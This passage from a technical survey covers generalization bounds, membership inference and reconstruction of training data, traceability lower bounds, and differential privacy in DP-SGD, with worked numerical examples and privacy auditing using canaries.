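The new bound matches the order of the generalization gaps much better than their sizes. It is 51 times the gap for the fully connected MNIST network, 30 times for the convolutional MNIST network, 13 times for Fashion-MNIST and about twice for CIFAR-10. Fashion-MNIST had four times the gap of the fully connected MNIST network, but their bounds, 48.0% and 44.7%, differ by less than the reported uncertainty of about four percentage points on each.

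Haghifam and colleagues attribute the test's success on CIFAR-10 to the large generalization gap. This is plausible because a model that does badly on the fresh candidate has a large gradient there and a small one at the training candidate. But the settings also differed in other ways that affect the test. For the same gradient difference, the CIFAR-10 schedule gave the observer roughly twice the signal-to-noise ratio of the convolutional MNIST schedule during the first 600 updates, and so about four times the evidence. The CIFAR-10 network also trained for more than three times as long. To isolate the effect of the gap, an experiment would keep the noise, step sizes, number of updates and number of training points the same and change only the gap, for example by giving some images random labels.

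These experiments show how loose the bound is. In three of the four cases it was too loose to predict the gap, though the theorem doesn't depend on these results.

### Extension to minibatches

Rodríguez-Gálvez, Bassi and colleagues (2020), in *On Random Subset Generalization Error Bounds and the Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics Algorithm*, extended the theorem to training that uses random batches and still adds Gaussian noise. An update whose batch doesn't include the hidden point costs nothing, because the observer can predict it as well as someone who knows the bit. In the other updates, the batch size $b$ replaces $n$ in the signal-to-noise ratio, so that with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$,

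$$s_t=\frac{\eta_t\|\zeta_t\|}{b\,\sigma_t}$$

In the worked example, using batches of 100 instead of all 1000 points would raise $s$ from 0.1 to 1 if the noise per update stayed the same. The hidden point would then be in only one update out of ten, but each of those would give a hundred times as much evidence. Without the test, the bound reaches 1 after 40 updates instead of 400. With the Bayesian test, it levels off at about 1.23, slightly above 1.18 because the steps are no longer small.

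The observer in this version knows which points went into each batch, so the bound does not account for the protection that hidden batches provide. This protection can be considerable when the signal is weak.

Small batches also make it more likely that a single update gives strong evidence. Suppose $s=3$ and the observer is undecided. A Gaussian centred halfway between the two candidates' centres predicts the update badly, because the parameters will almost certainly land near one centre or the other. Its cost is $s^2/8=1.125$ nats, more than the hidden bit contains. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues let the observer predict a mixture of two Gaussians instead, one around each centre. The cost is then at most

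$$-\ln\!\left(1-e_t+e_t\,e^{-s_t^2/2}\right)$$

which is 0.68 nats here and never exceeds $\ln2$ for an undecided observer. An undecided observer does better with the mixture formula once $s$ exceeds about 2.2, and with the single Gaussian below that. The final bound uses the cheaper of the two at every update.

If no gradient is longer than $L$, each term in the new bound is smaller than the corresponding term in the minibatch bound of Negrea and colleagues once the mean squared error of the belief falls below 1/8. Full-batch training in the worked example reaches this point after about 340 updates. The new bound's total becomes smaller only later, because its early terms are larger.

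### Noise that exists only in the proof

Ordinary training adds no noise, so the two Gaussian distributions shrink to single points, and the divergence between them is infinite whenever the candidates' gradients differ. One can still get a finite bound by adding noise only in the analysis. Neu and colleagues introduced this technique in 2021, and Wang and Mao tightened the result in 2022, according to *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

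The proof follows the real parameters $w_t$ and an imaginary copy $\tilde w_t$ side by side. Both move by the same updates, with all gradients computed at the real $w_t$, but the copy also receives Gaussian noise at every step. The training run itself doesn't change. The gap then splits into two parts:

$$\text{gap}(w_T)=\text{gap}(\tilde w_T)+\big[\text{gap}(w_T)-\text{gap}(\tilde w_T)\big]$$

The information that the noisy copy contains about the training data limits the first part of the generalization gap. The second part is the difference between the real model's gap and the copy's gap. More noise reduces the information but usually increases this difference. The difference stays small if small changes to the parameters hardly affect the loss, a property called flatness, or if they affect it equally on training and fresh data.

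Peng and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a common image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with different batch sizes. As the batches got smaller, the true gap fell but the 2022 bound rose. They attribute this to the bound's information term, which sums the variance of the updates and doesn't depend explicitly on flatness.

They fix this by shifting the imaginary copy as well as adding noise to it. The shift may depend on everything in the run, including the training data and the finished model. It moves the parameters towards their average over many training runs, but mainly in directions where the loss is flat. A copy close to that average contains little information about any particular training set. The bound has three parts: the information about the training set in the shifted, noisy copy, a penalty for the shift, and a penalty for the noise.

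The theorem assumes that the loss rarely takes extreme values and varies smoothly with the parameters. Computing the bound also requires the gradient of the expected loss on fresh data, and in some versions its curvature. Peng and colleagues estimated such quantities from held-out images. They trained six networks for each setting and measured the gap in a capped version of the logistic loss. As they varied the batch size and the learning rate, their bound followed the true gap and exceeded it by only a few percent. The information term still moved in the wrong direction when the learning rate changed, but this hardly affected the total.

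The information term had so little effect because the penalty for the shift made up nearly all of the bound. By definition, this penalty is the gap of the real model minus the gap of the shifted one. If the shift removes most of the gap, the penalty nearly equals the gap. Peng and colleagues estimated the penalty with held-out data. The close agreement is therefore little evidence that the information in the updates explains generalization. They list the dependence on population gradients as the bound's main limitation, and note that the information terms nearly vanish.

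*Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise* (Partohaghighi, 2026) lets the strength and shape of the proof's imaginary noise depend on past gradients and parameters, but not on the current batch or anything later. The noise can then be stronger in directions where the gradients have varied a lot. Earlier proofs fixed its strength and shape before training.

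Letting the noise strength depend on the training data can loosen the bound, because the strength can reveal something about the data. The proof compares the copy with a reference distribution that can't use the training data, and adds a penalty whenever their noise levels differ. For noise that is equally strong in all $D$ directions, the penalty per update is $\tfrac D2(r-1-\ln r)$, where $r$ is the ratio of the two variances. With a million parameters, a 1% mismatch in variance adds about 25 nats in a single update. Over 1000 updates with 50,000 training points, this alone would make the bound 0.5 for a loss between 0 and 1. The penalty disappears if the noise level can be computed without the training data, for instance from the blurred trajectory.

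The theorem doesn't show that adapting the noise lowers the bound. Partohaghighi describes ways to estimate the terms during training, but presents them as diagnostics, not certified bounds. The theorem also doesn't cover optimizers such as Adam, which adapt the real updates to past gradients.

### Do the virtual-noise bounds correspond to an attack?

With real Langevin noise, an observer who sees the updates and knows the other training points could carry out the running test in Theorem 4.2 as an attack, computing exactly the same beliefs. A small upper bound on the information in the trajectory therefore also limits how well such an observer can identify the training points.

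Imaginary noise does not protect anyone, because an attacker sees the real parameters. If the one-parameter example from the background section used imaginary noise instead of real noise, the best guess from the blurred value after one update would be right 69% of the time, while anyone who saw the real value would be right every time.

For a loss between 0 and 1, the information term is $\sqrt{I/(2n)}$, where $I$ is the information the blurred copy contains about the whole training set. The same expression limits the average advantage of a membership test that sees only the copy. A developer could turn this into real protection by adding the noise to the finished parameters before publishing them, but would have to accept any resulting loss of accuracy.

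Even this is impractical with the shifted copy of Peng and colleagues, because computing the shift requires the average result of training on many different datasets and the gradient of the loss on the whole population. A developer with that much data would do better to train on it.

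## Accurate learners whose training points are identifiable although the gap is small

A large generalization gap always makes training points identifiable, but they can also be identifiable when the gap is small. A learner that outputs the average of its training data can have a gap of 0.001 while a test flags 95% of its training points and only 1% of fresh ones.

### A learner that outputs an average

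Let each data point $z$ be a vector of $D$ numbers, each either $+1/\sqrt D$ or $-1/\sqrt D$, so $z$ has norm 1. For now, the signs are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. The loss is $\tfrac12\|w-z\|^2$, and the learner outputs the average $w$ of its $n$ training points, which minimizes the training loss.

To test whether a point was in the data, an observer computes the inner product $\langle w,z\rangle$, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. For a training point $z_i$, it is

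$$\langle w,z_i\rangle=\frac1n+\frac1n\sum_{j\ne i}\langle z_j,z_i\rangle$$

The term $1/n$ is the point's own contribution to the average. Each of the other inner products is a sum of $D$ random signs divided by $D$, so it has mean zero and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt D$. Together they add noise with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{nD}$. For a fresh point, the inner product consists of this noise alone. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore

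$$s=\frac{1/n}{1/\sqrt{nD}}=\sqrt{D/n}$$

which is the ratio found earlier for an update that averages all $n$ gradients. Training points become identifiable once $D$ is of order $n$. In many dimensions, random vectors are nearly at right angles to one another, so each training point shifts the average in a direction that the other points hardly affect.

The training loss is $\tfrac12(1-\|w\|^2)$ and the expected loss on fresh data is $\tfrac12(1+\|w\|^2)$, so the generalization gap is $\|w\|^2$. This is $1/n$ on average, whatever the value of $D$.

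| Training points $n$ | Dimensions $D$ | Gap | $s$ | Advantage | True positive rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,600 | 0.01 | 4 | 0.95 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 1,600 | 0.0001 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 160,000 | 0.0001 | 4 | 0.95 | 95% |

More data always shrinks the gap, but it hides the individual points only if the number of dimensions doesn't grow as well.

An observer who sees only losses can run the same test, because the loss at $z$ equals $\tfrac12\|w\|^2+\tfrac12-\langle w,z\rangle$. With $n=1000$ and $D=16{,}000$, the losses at training points cluster around 0.4995 and those at fresh points around 0.5005, each with a standard deviation of 0.00025. A threshold at 0.5 misclassifies 2.3% of each group. The attack of Yeom and colleagues has an advantage of only 0.001 here, because its advantage equals the gap. The gap is the difference between the two average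 losses, but the accuracy of the best test depends on the size of that difference relative to the spread of the losses, so even a tiny gap is easy to detect if the spread is much smaller.

### The fingerprinting argument

The averaging learner has no step that hides its data. A learner that adds noise or ignores some of the points might reveal less and be just as accurate, but fingerprinting arguments show that there is a limit to how much less it can reveal. The name comes from codes that mark each copy of a digital file so that its owner can trace a leaked copy to the person who leaked it.

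Start with one coordinate. A coin lands on $+1$ or $-1$ with average value $c$, and the learner sees $n$ tosses $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and outputs a number $f$. Let $h(c)$ be the average output for a coin with average $c$. A toss $x$ has probability $(1+cx)/2$, and the derivative of the logarithm of this probability is $(x-c)/(1-c^2)$. Differentiating $h$ gives

$$(1-c^2)\,h'(c)=\mathbb{E}\Big[f\sum_{i=1}^n(x_i-c)\Big]$$

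The left side measures how strongly the output responds to a change in the coin, and the right side measures the correlation between the output and the training tosses. The learner gets information about $c$ only from these tosses, so its output can't vary with $c$ without being correlated with them. A fresh toss is uncorrelated with the output.

A learner that outputs 0.3 whatever it sees has $h'=0$ and reveals nothing, and it is perfectly accurate if $c$ happens to be 0.3. The argument therefore has to cover many coins at once. Draw $c$ at random with a density proportional to $(1-c^2)^{\kappa/2-1}$, where a larger $\kappa$ concentrates $c$ around zero. Integrating by parts turns the average of the left side into $\kappa\,\mathbb{E}[c f]$, an identity that Thomas Steinke and Jonathan Ullman proved in 2017. Adding it up over all $D$ coordinates, with $\mu$ for the true mean of the data,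 gives

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{i=1}^n\langle w,z_i-\mu\rangle=\kappa\,\mathbb{E}\langle w,\mu\rangle,\qquad \mathbb{E}\|\mu\|^2=\frac1{\kappa+1}$$

The excess risk is the learner's expected loss on fresh data minus the smallest expected loss that any parameters could achieve. In the averaging problem it equals $\tfrac12\|w-\mu\|^2$, which is $1/(2n)$ or less on average for the averaging learner. Now take any learner whose excess risk is at most $\alpha$ for every such distribution. Expanding the square shows that $\langle w,\mu\rangle$ is on average at least $\tfrac12\mathbb{E}\|\mu\|^2-\alpha$. If we choose $\kappa$ so that $\mathbb{E}\|\mu\|^2=4\alpha$, this is at least $\alpha$, and the identity gives a total correlation with the training points of at least

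$$\kappa\alpha=\tfrac14-\alpha$$

The $n$ correlations of the averaging learner, each about $1/n$, add up to almost 1, so it meets this requirement easily.

A few points can't account for the total. If $D$ is at least $32n$, the training vectors are close enough to perpendicular that the squared correlations add up to at most about $2\|w\|^2$. An accurate learner has $\|w\|^2$ below $12\alpha$ on average, because its $w$ must be close to $\mu$ and $\mu$ is short. If $m$ points accounted for a total of $\tfrac14$, their squares would add up to at least $1/(16m)$, so $m$ is at least roughly $1/(384\alpha)$. The constant $1/384$ is poor, since the averaging learner needs only about $1/(2\alpha)$ points and reveals nearly all of them. But the number of points any accurate learner reveals still grows in proportion to the number it needs for learning.

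### How many points every accurate learner reveals

This example is a special case of stochastic convex optimization. The learner receives $n$ points from an unknown distribution and chooses parameters within a ball of radius 1. The loss has a bounded slope and is convex in the parameters, so every local minimum is a global minimum. Good learners reach an excess risk of $\alpha$ with about $1/\alpha^2$ training points, however large $D$ is. About $1/\alpha$ points are enough if the loss is also strongly convex, as in the averaging problem, which means that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere.

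Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization*, proved that an accurate learner's CMI must be of the same order as these sample sizes. They constructed a problem for which every learner with excess risk $\alpha$ has a CMI of at least order $1/\alpha^2$ on some distribution, and a strongly convex problem for which the CMI is at least of order $1/\alpha$. Both results require $D$ to be at least of order $n^2\log n$.

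Information about the hidden bits need not identify any single point, as the published parity of 100 coin tosses showed. Attias and colleagues therefore also constructed a test that flags a constant fraction of the training points when the learner uses about as many points as it needs. The probability that the test flags even one of $n$ fresh points can be made arbitrarily small if $D$ is large enough. The information about each point separately, summed over all points, has the same lower bound as the CMI.

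The lower limit on CMI depends on the accuracy and not on the size of the dataset. A learner with more data than it needs can train on a random subset of about $1/\alpha^2$ points and ignore the rest. Its CMI is then at most of order $1/\alpha^2$, so the limit is tight. But a learner can't reach the best possible accuracy for its $n$ points while relying on only a few of them. If its output depended on $k$ training points, its CMI would be at most $k\ln(2n)$, so $k$ must be within a logarithmic factor of $n$.

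Voitovych, Haghifam and colleagues (2025), in *On the Dichotomy Between Privacy and Traceability in ℓp Stochastic Convex Optimization*, determined how accurate a learner has to be before this happens. They call a learner $(\xi,m)$-traceable if some test flags at least $m$ of its training points on average and flags a fresh point with probability at most $\xi$. For the usual Euclidean measure of length, they proved that there are problems on which every learner with excess risk $\alpha$ is traceable with $m$ of order $1/\alpha^2$, as long as $\alpha$ is below a threshold of order

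$$\frac{\sqrt D}{n\sqrt{\log(1/\xi)}}$$

Apart from the logarithm, this threshold is the lowest excess risk that differentially private learners can reach. Every learner with excess risk just below it is traceable, while some learners above it are differentially private, so no test can reliably identify even one of their training points.

For example, suppose $n=10{,}000$ and $D=1{,}000{,}000$, ignoring constants and logarithms. No learner can guarantee an excess risk below $1/\sqrt n=0.01$, and private learners can reach about 0.1. A learner with an excess risk of 0.05 has to reveal about 400 points, and one with the optimal 0.01 has to reveal a constant fraction of the 10,000. If $D$ were only 10,000, private learners could also reach about 0.01.

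For a learner with optimal accuracy, this result requires $D$ to be only of order $n\log(1/\xi)$, much less than $n^2\log n$. Voitovych and colleagues proved a similar threshold for $\ell_p$ norms with $p$ above 2, which give more weight to large coordinates. Nobody knows the best excess risk of private learners for those norms, so there may be a range of accuracies where neither result applies.

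### From recognizing points to reconstructing them

The tests so far need a candidate point to examine. *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* shows that an adversary who controls the data distribution doesn't need to be given one. The adversary draws a list of $n^2/\delta$ candidates, where $\delta$ is the failure probability they will tolerate, and has the training data drawn at random from this list. After training, the adversary runs the membership test on every candidate and outputs the ones it flags.

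With $n=1000$ and $\delta=0.01$, the list has 100 million candidates, so the false positive rate must be about $10^{-10}$ to avoid false alarms. For the averaging learner with $D=100n$, the signal-to-noise ratio is 10, and even this strict test detects nearly all training points. The adversary therefore recovers nearly all of the training data, and everything it outputs is very likely to be a training point.

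If there are too many possible data points to list, the adversary can divide them into a manageable number of categories and use the model to compute one candidate for each. For convex optimization at the optimal sample size, this recovers a constant fraction of the training set in reasonable computing time. In both versions, the adversary designs the data distribution and knows its parameters. The result therefore shows that a learner can be accurate and still allow this recovery, but someone attacking a model trained on ordinary data has much less control.

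### Information in the losses

Losses reveal at most as much as the parameters, so the theorems of Attias and colleagues and of Voitovych and colleagues leave open whether an accurate learner could reveal its training points through its parameters but not its losses. Yueksel (2026) proved in *An Accuracy–Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information* that this is impossible for a class of convex problems.

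The class consists of linear predictors, whose loss depends on a data point only through $\langle w,z\rangle$, with a penalty that grows with the length of $w$. It includes the averaging problem and a form of logistic regression. For each candidate pair, the observer sees the difference between the model's losses at the two candidates, plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\tau$. If the learner has excess risk at most $\alpha$ on every distribution in a certain family, uses about as few points as possible, and $D$ is at least a constant times $n$, then in the worst case the $n$ noisy differences contain

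$$\text{about}\quad\frac{n}{1+(\tau/\alpha)^2}\quad\text{bits}$$

about which candidates the learner trained on. "About" here allows for a constant factor, and the proven constants are far apart: for the averaging problem, roughly 0.0004 in the lower limit and 6.9 in the upper one.

Without noise, an accurate learner's losses therefore reveal a constant fraction of a bit for every training point. Noise as large as the excess risk still leaves a constant fraction, but beyond that the information falls inversely with the square of the noise's standard deviation. The averaging learner with $n=1000$ and $D=64{,}000$ has an excess risk of about 0.0005, and each of its loss differences is centred on either $0.001$ or $-0.001$. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, which is 2% of a typical loss, reduces the information from roughly 900 bits to about 7, and the advantage of the best test on a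 single pair to 0.08.

This protection depends on the observer getting only one noisy reading per pair. An observer who could repeat the query with new noise each time could average the noise away, and one who has the parameters doesn't need the losses.

Yueksel measured the information for the averaging learner and a logistic version of it, with $D=64n$ and between 50 and 3000 training points. Without noise, the estimates were always between 0.89 and 0.92 bits per pair, out of a possible 1. This agrees with a direct calculation. Yueksel drew the true mean of the data at random, which adds some noise to the loss differences, so the sign of a difference should identify the training point in about 97% of pairs.

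Two learners can reveal the same amount through their parameters but very different amounts through noisy losses. Yueksel compares the averaging learner with one that minimizes a loss whose penalty grows with the fourth power of the length of $w$. The second learner outputs the same average multiplied by about $n^{1/3}$. Anyone with the parameters can undo the scaling, but the loss differences are also $n^{1/3}$ times larger, so the same noise hides less. With a million training points and noise of 0.0001, the averaging learner's loss differences contain at most 300 bits, while the other learner's contain at least 125,000 when the true mean is zero.

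### Generalization bounds that stay constant while the gap vanishes

The CMI bound on the gap is proportional to $\sqrt{\mathrm{CMI}/n}$. If a learner needs a CMI of order $n$ to be accurate, the bound stays above a positive constant however large $n$ is. Yet in all of these problems the gap goes to zero as $n$ grows. In Yueksel's class, for example, the gap is at most $4L/\sqrt n$ for any learner that keeps its parameters within the unit ball, where $L$ is the largest slope of the loss.

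| | $n=50$ | $n=3000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gap of the averaging learner | 0.017 | 0.00033 |
| Bound from the information in the loss differences | at least 2.1 | at least 2.1 |

In Yueksel's measurements, the bound was between 128 and 6290 times the gap, and it was also above the simple limit of $4/\sqrt n$, which doesn't involve information. As with the average of 100 coin tosses, the bound is loose because the actual loss differences, of order $1/n$, are far smaller than the range of the loss. Replacing the range with the typical size of the loss differences repairs the bound. But that typical size is already a bound on the gap, and in the measurements it was only 12–13% too high, so the information adds nothing.

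Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2022), in *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods*, had found the same failure for gradient descent without noise. In their construction, the data points are lists of random bits with so many coordinates that some are 0 in every training point by chance. Gradient descent moves exactly these coordinates of the parameters clearly away from zero. With $n=10$, the construction has 153,600 coordinates, of which about 150 are 0 in all ten training points. A fresh point has zeros in all of them with probability about $2^{-150}$, so an observer who knows the candidate pairs can recover every hidden bit. The bound therefore stays constant as $n$ grows, while the gap is of order $1/\sqrt n$.

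The result also covers bounds that add noise to the final parameters only in the proof, when that noise is equally strong in every direction. Noise weak enough to leave the loss nearly unchanged doesn't hide which coordinates moved, but noise strong enough to hide them changes the loss by a constant amount. So no noise level gives a bound that vanishes, even if the person doing the proof knows the data distribution.

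Livni (2024), in *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds*, showed that a similar bound fails for every accurate learner, not only gradient descent. This bound uses the mutual information between the parameters and the training set, without conditioning on candidate pairs. On the averaging problem, this information must grow in proportion to $D$, so for a fixed $n$ the bound becomes useless as $D$ increases.

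Livni left open whether conditioning on the pairs would help, and noted that a learner can always reduce its CMI by training on a subset. With a million points, a learner that uses only 1000 has a CMI of order 1000, and the bound guarantees an excess risk of at most about $\sqrt{1000/10^6}\approx0.03$, ignoring constants. A learner that uses all the data can reach an excess risk of about 0.001. Livni asked whether any learner could achieve this optimal accuracy with a CMI well below $\sqrt n$, which is 1000 in this example.

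Attias and colleagues show that a learner with excess risk 0.001 has a conditional mutual information (CMI) of about a million in the worst case. Training on a subset of the data is therefore essentially the best one can do with CMI bounds. For a learner with excess risk $\alpha$, the worst-case CMI bound on the generalization gap is at least of order $1/(\alpha\sqrt n)$, so a guarantee that holds for every distribution is at least the larger of $\alpha$ and this bound. The best compromise is $\alpha=n^{-1/4}$, which is about 0.03 for a million points.

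### Accurate learners that can hide their data

The theorems that cover every learner all show that, for each accurate learner, there is some distribution on which its training points can be identified. They don't show that this happens on a particular distribution chosen in advance. For example, as with the coin of average 0.3, a learner that always outputs the best parameters for one distribution is perfect on that distribution, and its output contains no information about its training points. Yueksel's lower bound is an average over many distributions whose true means are close to zero, where each point provides little information and the learner has to combine them all.

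In low dimensions, an accurate learner can keep most of its training points hidden. In the averaging problem, a learner can round its parameters to a grid fine enough to add at most $\alpha$ to its excess risk. According to Yueksel, the loss differences then contain at most $D\log_2(1+4/\alpha)$ bits. With $D=10$ and $\alpha=0.0001$, this is 153 bits, while the learner needs about 5000 training points.

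A learner doesn't always have to reveal its training data, even when there are many dimensions and the training set is large. Voitovych and colleagues give the example of finding the one coordinate, out of $D$, whose average isn't zero. This takes about $\log(D)/\alpha^2$ points if that average is $\alpha$. The natural learner outputs only a coordinate and a sign, and with enough data it outputs the right ones whichever points it was trained on. With a million coordinates, its output contains at most 21 bits. The averaging learner reveals much more because its output has to be accurate in every coordinate.

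Binary classification is the most important contrast, because a learner can be accurate there while few of its training points are identifiable. The VC dimension of a class of classifiers is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Voitovych and colleagues showed that any class with a finite VC dimension $d$ has a learner that needs about as few training points as possible, and that a test with a very low false positive rate can identify at most about $d\log^2 n$ of its $n$ training points. With $d=10$ and a million training points, this is about 1900 points, or 0.2% of the data, if we ignore the constant.

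The simplest case is a classifier that labels a number positive if it is at or above a cut-off. A learner can use the smallest positive training example as its cut-off. An observer who knows the candidate pairs learns that this example was in the training data and that any positive candidate below it was not. On average there is only about one such candidate, regardless of the size of the training set. Yet no differentially private algorithm can learn cut-offs on the whole real line. In convex optimization, a learner that is too accurate to be private must be traceable, but this is not true in classification.

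The result for classification shows what some accurate learner can achieve, but other accurate learners may reveal far more. A learner could store its entire training set in the distant decimal places of the cut-off without noticeably changing any prediction. The limit of $d\log^2 n$ is also useful only when $d$ is much smaller than $n$. Experiments with random labels showed that large neural networks can fit arbitrary labels on their whole training set, so their VC dimension is at least $n$ and the limit does not rule out a test that flags every point.

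## How much evidence survives in the finished model

Most people who obtain a model see only its finished parameters or its predictions, so they can't identify training samples better than someone who observed the whole training trajectory. How much worse they do depends on how well later updates hide the traces of earlier ones.

The one-parameter example from the background section is simple enough for an exact comparison. The hidden data point is 4 or 8, and each noisy update has a signal-to-noise ratio of 1. The loss pulls $w$ towards the data, so every update multiplies the previous value of $w$ by 0.9, which shrinks both the signal and the noise from earlier updates. After $T$ updates, the two possible means of $w_T$ differ by $1-0.9^T$, and the noise in $w_T$ has variance $0.01\,(1-0.81^T)/0.19$.

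| Updates | Strength, all updates | Strength, finished model | Error, all updates | Error, finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 31% | 31% |
| 16 | 4 | 3.6 | 2.3% | 3.5% |
| 100 | 10 | 4.4 | under 0.0001% | 1.5% |

The centres never lie more than 1 apart, and the noise settles at a standard deviation of 0.23. Someone who sees only the finished model therefore guesses wrong at least 1.5% of the time, however long training continues, while the evidence in the trajectory keeps growing. *The Last Iterate Advantage* (Steinke, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) describes several proofs of the same pattern for private training with smooth, convex losses.

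A linear loss has the same gradient everywhere, so later updates do not counteract earlier ones. The finished parameters are the starting point plus the sum of all updates. Swapping the candidates shifts this sum by $T$ times the shift in one update, while the noise grows only by a factor of $\sqrt T$. The strength of the evidence in the finished model is therefore $s\sqrt T$, the same as for the whole trajectory.

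### Differential privacy as a limit on tests

Instead of working out the best test for each training procedure, a developer can train in a way that limits every test. A training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one point and any set $O$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in O]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D')\in O]+\delta$$

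Here $\varepsilon$ limits the factor by which one training point can change the probability of an outcome, and $\delta$, often $10^{-5}$, is a small allowance for exceptions. According to *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026), the standard proofs for private training treat every intermediate model as part of the output. Their guarantees therefore hold against an observer who sees all of those models, and also against anyone who sees less.

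To turn the definition into a limit on tests, let $D$ contain the target point and $D'$ lack it, and let $O$ be all outputs that the test does not flag. Without the target, the output falls in $O$ with probability one minus the false positive rate (FPR). With the target, it falls in $O$ whenever the test misses the target, and this probability is the false negative rate (FNR). The definition, with $D'$ on the left, gives

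$$\text{FPR}+e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FNR}\ge 1-\delta$$

Applying the same argument to the flagged outputs gives $\text{FNR}+e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR}\ge1-\delta$, so no test can make both errors rare when $\varepsilon$ is small. The table shows the highest possible true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate, with $\delta=10^{-5}$.

| $\varepsilon$ | Any procedure with this guarantee | Full-batch training with Gaussian noise |
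|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 55% | 8% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 25% |

The two columns differ because $\varepsilon$ describes the most revealing outputs a procedure can produce. With Gaussian noise, these outputs are very rare, and a typical output reveals much less. A formula from Dong and colleagues converts $\varepsilon$ of 1, 4 and 8 under Gaussian noise to strengths $S$ of about 0.27, 0.93 and 1.7.

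Adding the two inequalities shows that any test's advantage is at most $(e^{\varepsilon}-1+2\delta)/(e^{\varepsilon}+1)$, which is 0.46 at $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0$ and never exceeds 1. For a loss between 0 and 1, the generalization gap is no larger than the best test's advantage, so the same limit applies to the gap, provided that the privacy guarantee covers replacing one training point with another. With $\delta=0$ the limit is below $\varepsilon/2$, less than half of the limit that follows from mutual information.

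### Clipping and noise

The usual way to train privately is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. It changes the ordinary minibatch update in two ways:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\frac{\eta}{b}\left(\sum_{i\in\text{batch}}\text{clip}_C\big(\nabla\ell(w_t,z_i)\big)+\sigma C\,\varepsilon_t\right),\qquad \text{clip}_C(g)=g\cdot\min\left\{1,\frac{C}{\|g\|}\right\}$$

Clipping caps the length of each gradient at $C$. With $C=1$, a gradient of length 5 keeps its direction but shrinks to length 1, and a gradient of length 0.3 is unchanged. The procedure then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ in every direction. Removing a record changes the sum of gradients by at most $C$, so the record's signal-to-noise ratio in any one update is at most $1/\sigma$, however large its gradient was before clipping.

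The guarantee for the whole run has to account for thousands of updates. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) reports that adding up the updates' separate values of $\varepsilon$ gives totals above 10,000 for accurate neural networks. Methods that track the distribution of the log-likelihood ratio through training prove that the total is below 10 for the same runs.

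Clipping limits how much noise a developer needs to hide a record, but some researchers had conjectured that it protects the data even without noise. Nasr and colleagues tested this with a canary, a data point inserted on purpose to see whether a test can detect it. They trained 1,000 image classifiers with the canary and 1,000 without it, clipping the gradients but adding no noise, and looked only at each finished model's loss on the canary. They found that $\varepsilon$ was at least 41 with $C=10$ and at least 23 with $C=0.1$, so clipping alone did not hide the canary. With 2,000 models, the highest lower bound they could have found was 44.

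### Swapping a record or removing it

Most software for private training calculates $\varepsilon$ for adding or removing a record, although replacing one can change the clipped sum by twice as much. Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Membership*, argue that this calculation overstates the protection of people whose presence in the data is already known. For example, if everyone knows that a hospital trained on all its patients, an attacker wants to learn a patient's diagnosis, which requires distinguishing two versions of the same record.

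A guarantee of $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ for removing one training example implies a guarantee of $(2\varepsilon,(1+e^{\varepsilon})\delta)$ for swapping one example for another. A removal guarantee of $(4,10^{-5})$ therefore implies a swapping guarantee of $(8,0.00056)$. For full-batch training with Gaussian noise, the highest true positive rate an attack can reach at 1% false positives rises from 8% for removal to 32% for swapping.

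Pradhan and colleagues compared leakage with the guarantees for removing a sample and for swapping one, using pairs of canaries whose gradients had length $C$ and opposite directions. In one version, they first trained a model without privacy to find the parameter that moved least, then put the whole canary gradient into that parameter. The finished models leaked more than the removal guarantee would allow if it were applied to swaps, but stayed within the guarantee for swaps.

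### Turning tests into audits

An audit runs a membership test on a training procedure many times, with and without a canary, and counts the errors. Rearranging the inequalities above gives a lower limit on $\varepsilon$:

$$\varepsilon\ge\ln\max\left\{\frac{1-\delta-\text{FPR}}{\text{FNR}},\ \frac{1-\delta-\text{FNR}}{\text{FPR}}\right\}$$

The measured error rates are estimates, so careful auditors calculate $\varepsilon$ from the highest rates that are plausible given their number of runs. A proof gives an upper bound on $\varepsilon$ and an audit gives a lower bound. If the lower bound exceeds the upper bound, the software has a bug or the proof is wrong. If it is much smaller, the test may be weak or the proof may be too pessimistic for that observer, and the audit alone can't show which. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) points out that audits also work on models without a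 formal guarantee.

Establishing a large $\varepsilon$ requires measuring very rare errors, so this method needs many training runs. With 1,000 models trained on the canary and 1,000 trained without it, even if the test makes no errors, we can only conclude with 95% confidence that its false positive rate is below 0.37%. The audit's lower bound on $\varepsilon$ is then 5.6, even if the true value is 50.

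Nasr and colleagues avoided this by using the known shape of the noise. If the noise is Gaussian, frequent errors are enough to estimate the signal's strength, which determines how often rare errors occur. For a test with 23% false positives and 31% true positives, the general inequality shows only $\varepsilon\ge0.3$. For Gaussian noise, the same rates imply a signal strength of 0.24, which corresponds to an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.9. In one comparison, the general method needed 100 million observations to come close to the true $\varepsilon$, while the Gaussian method needed 1,000.

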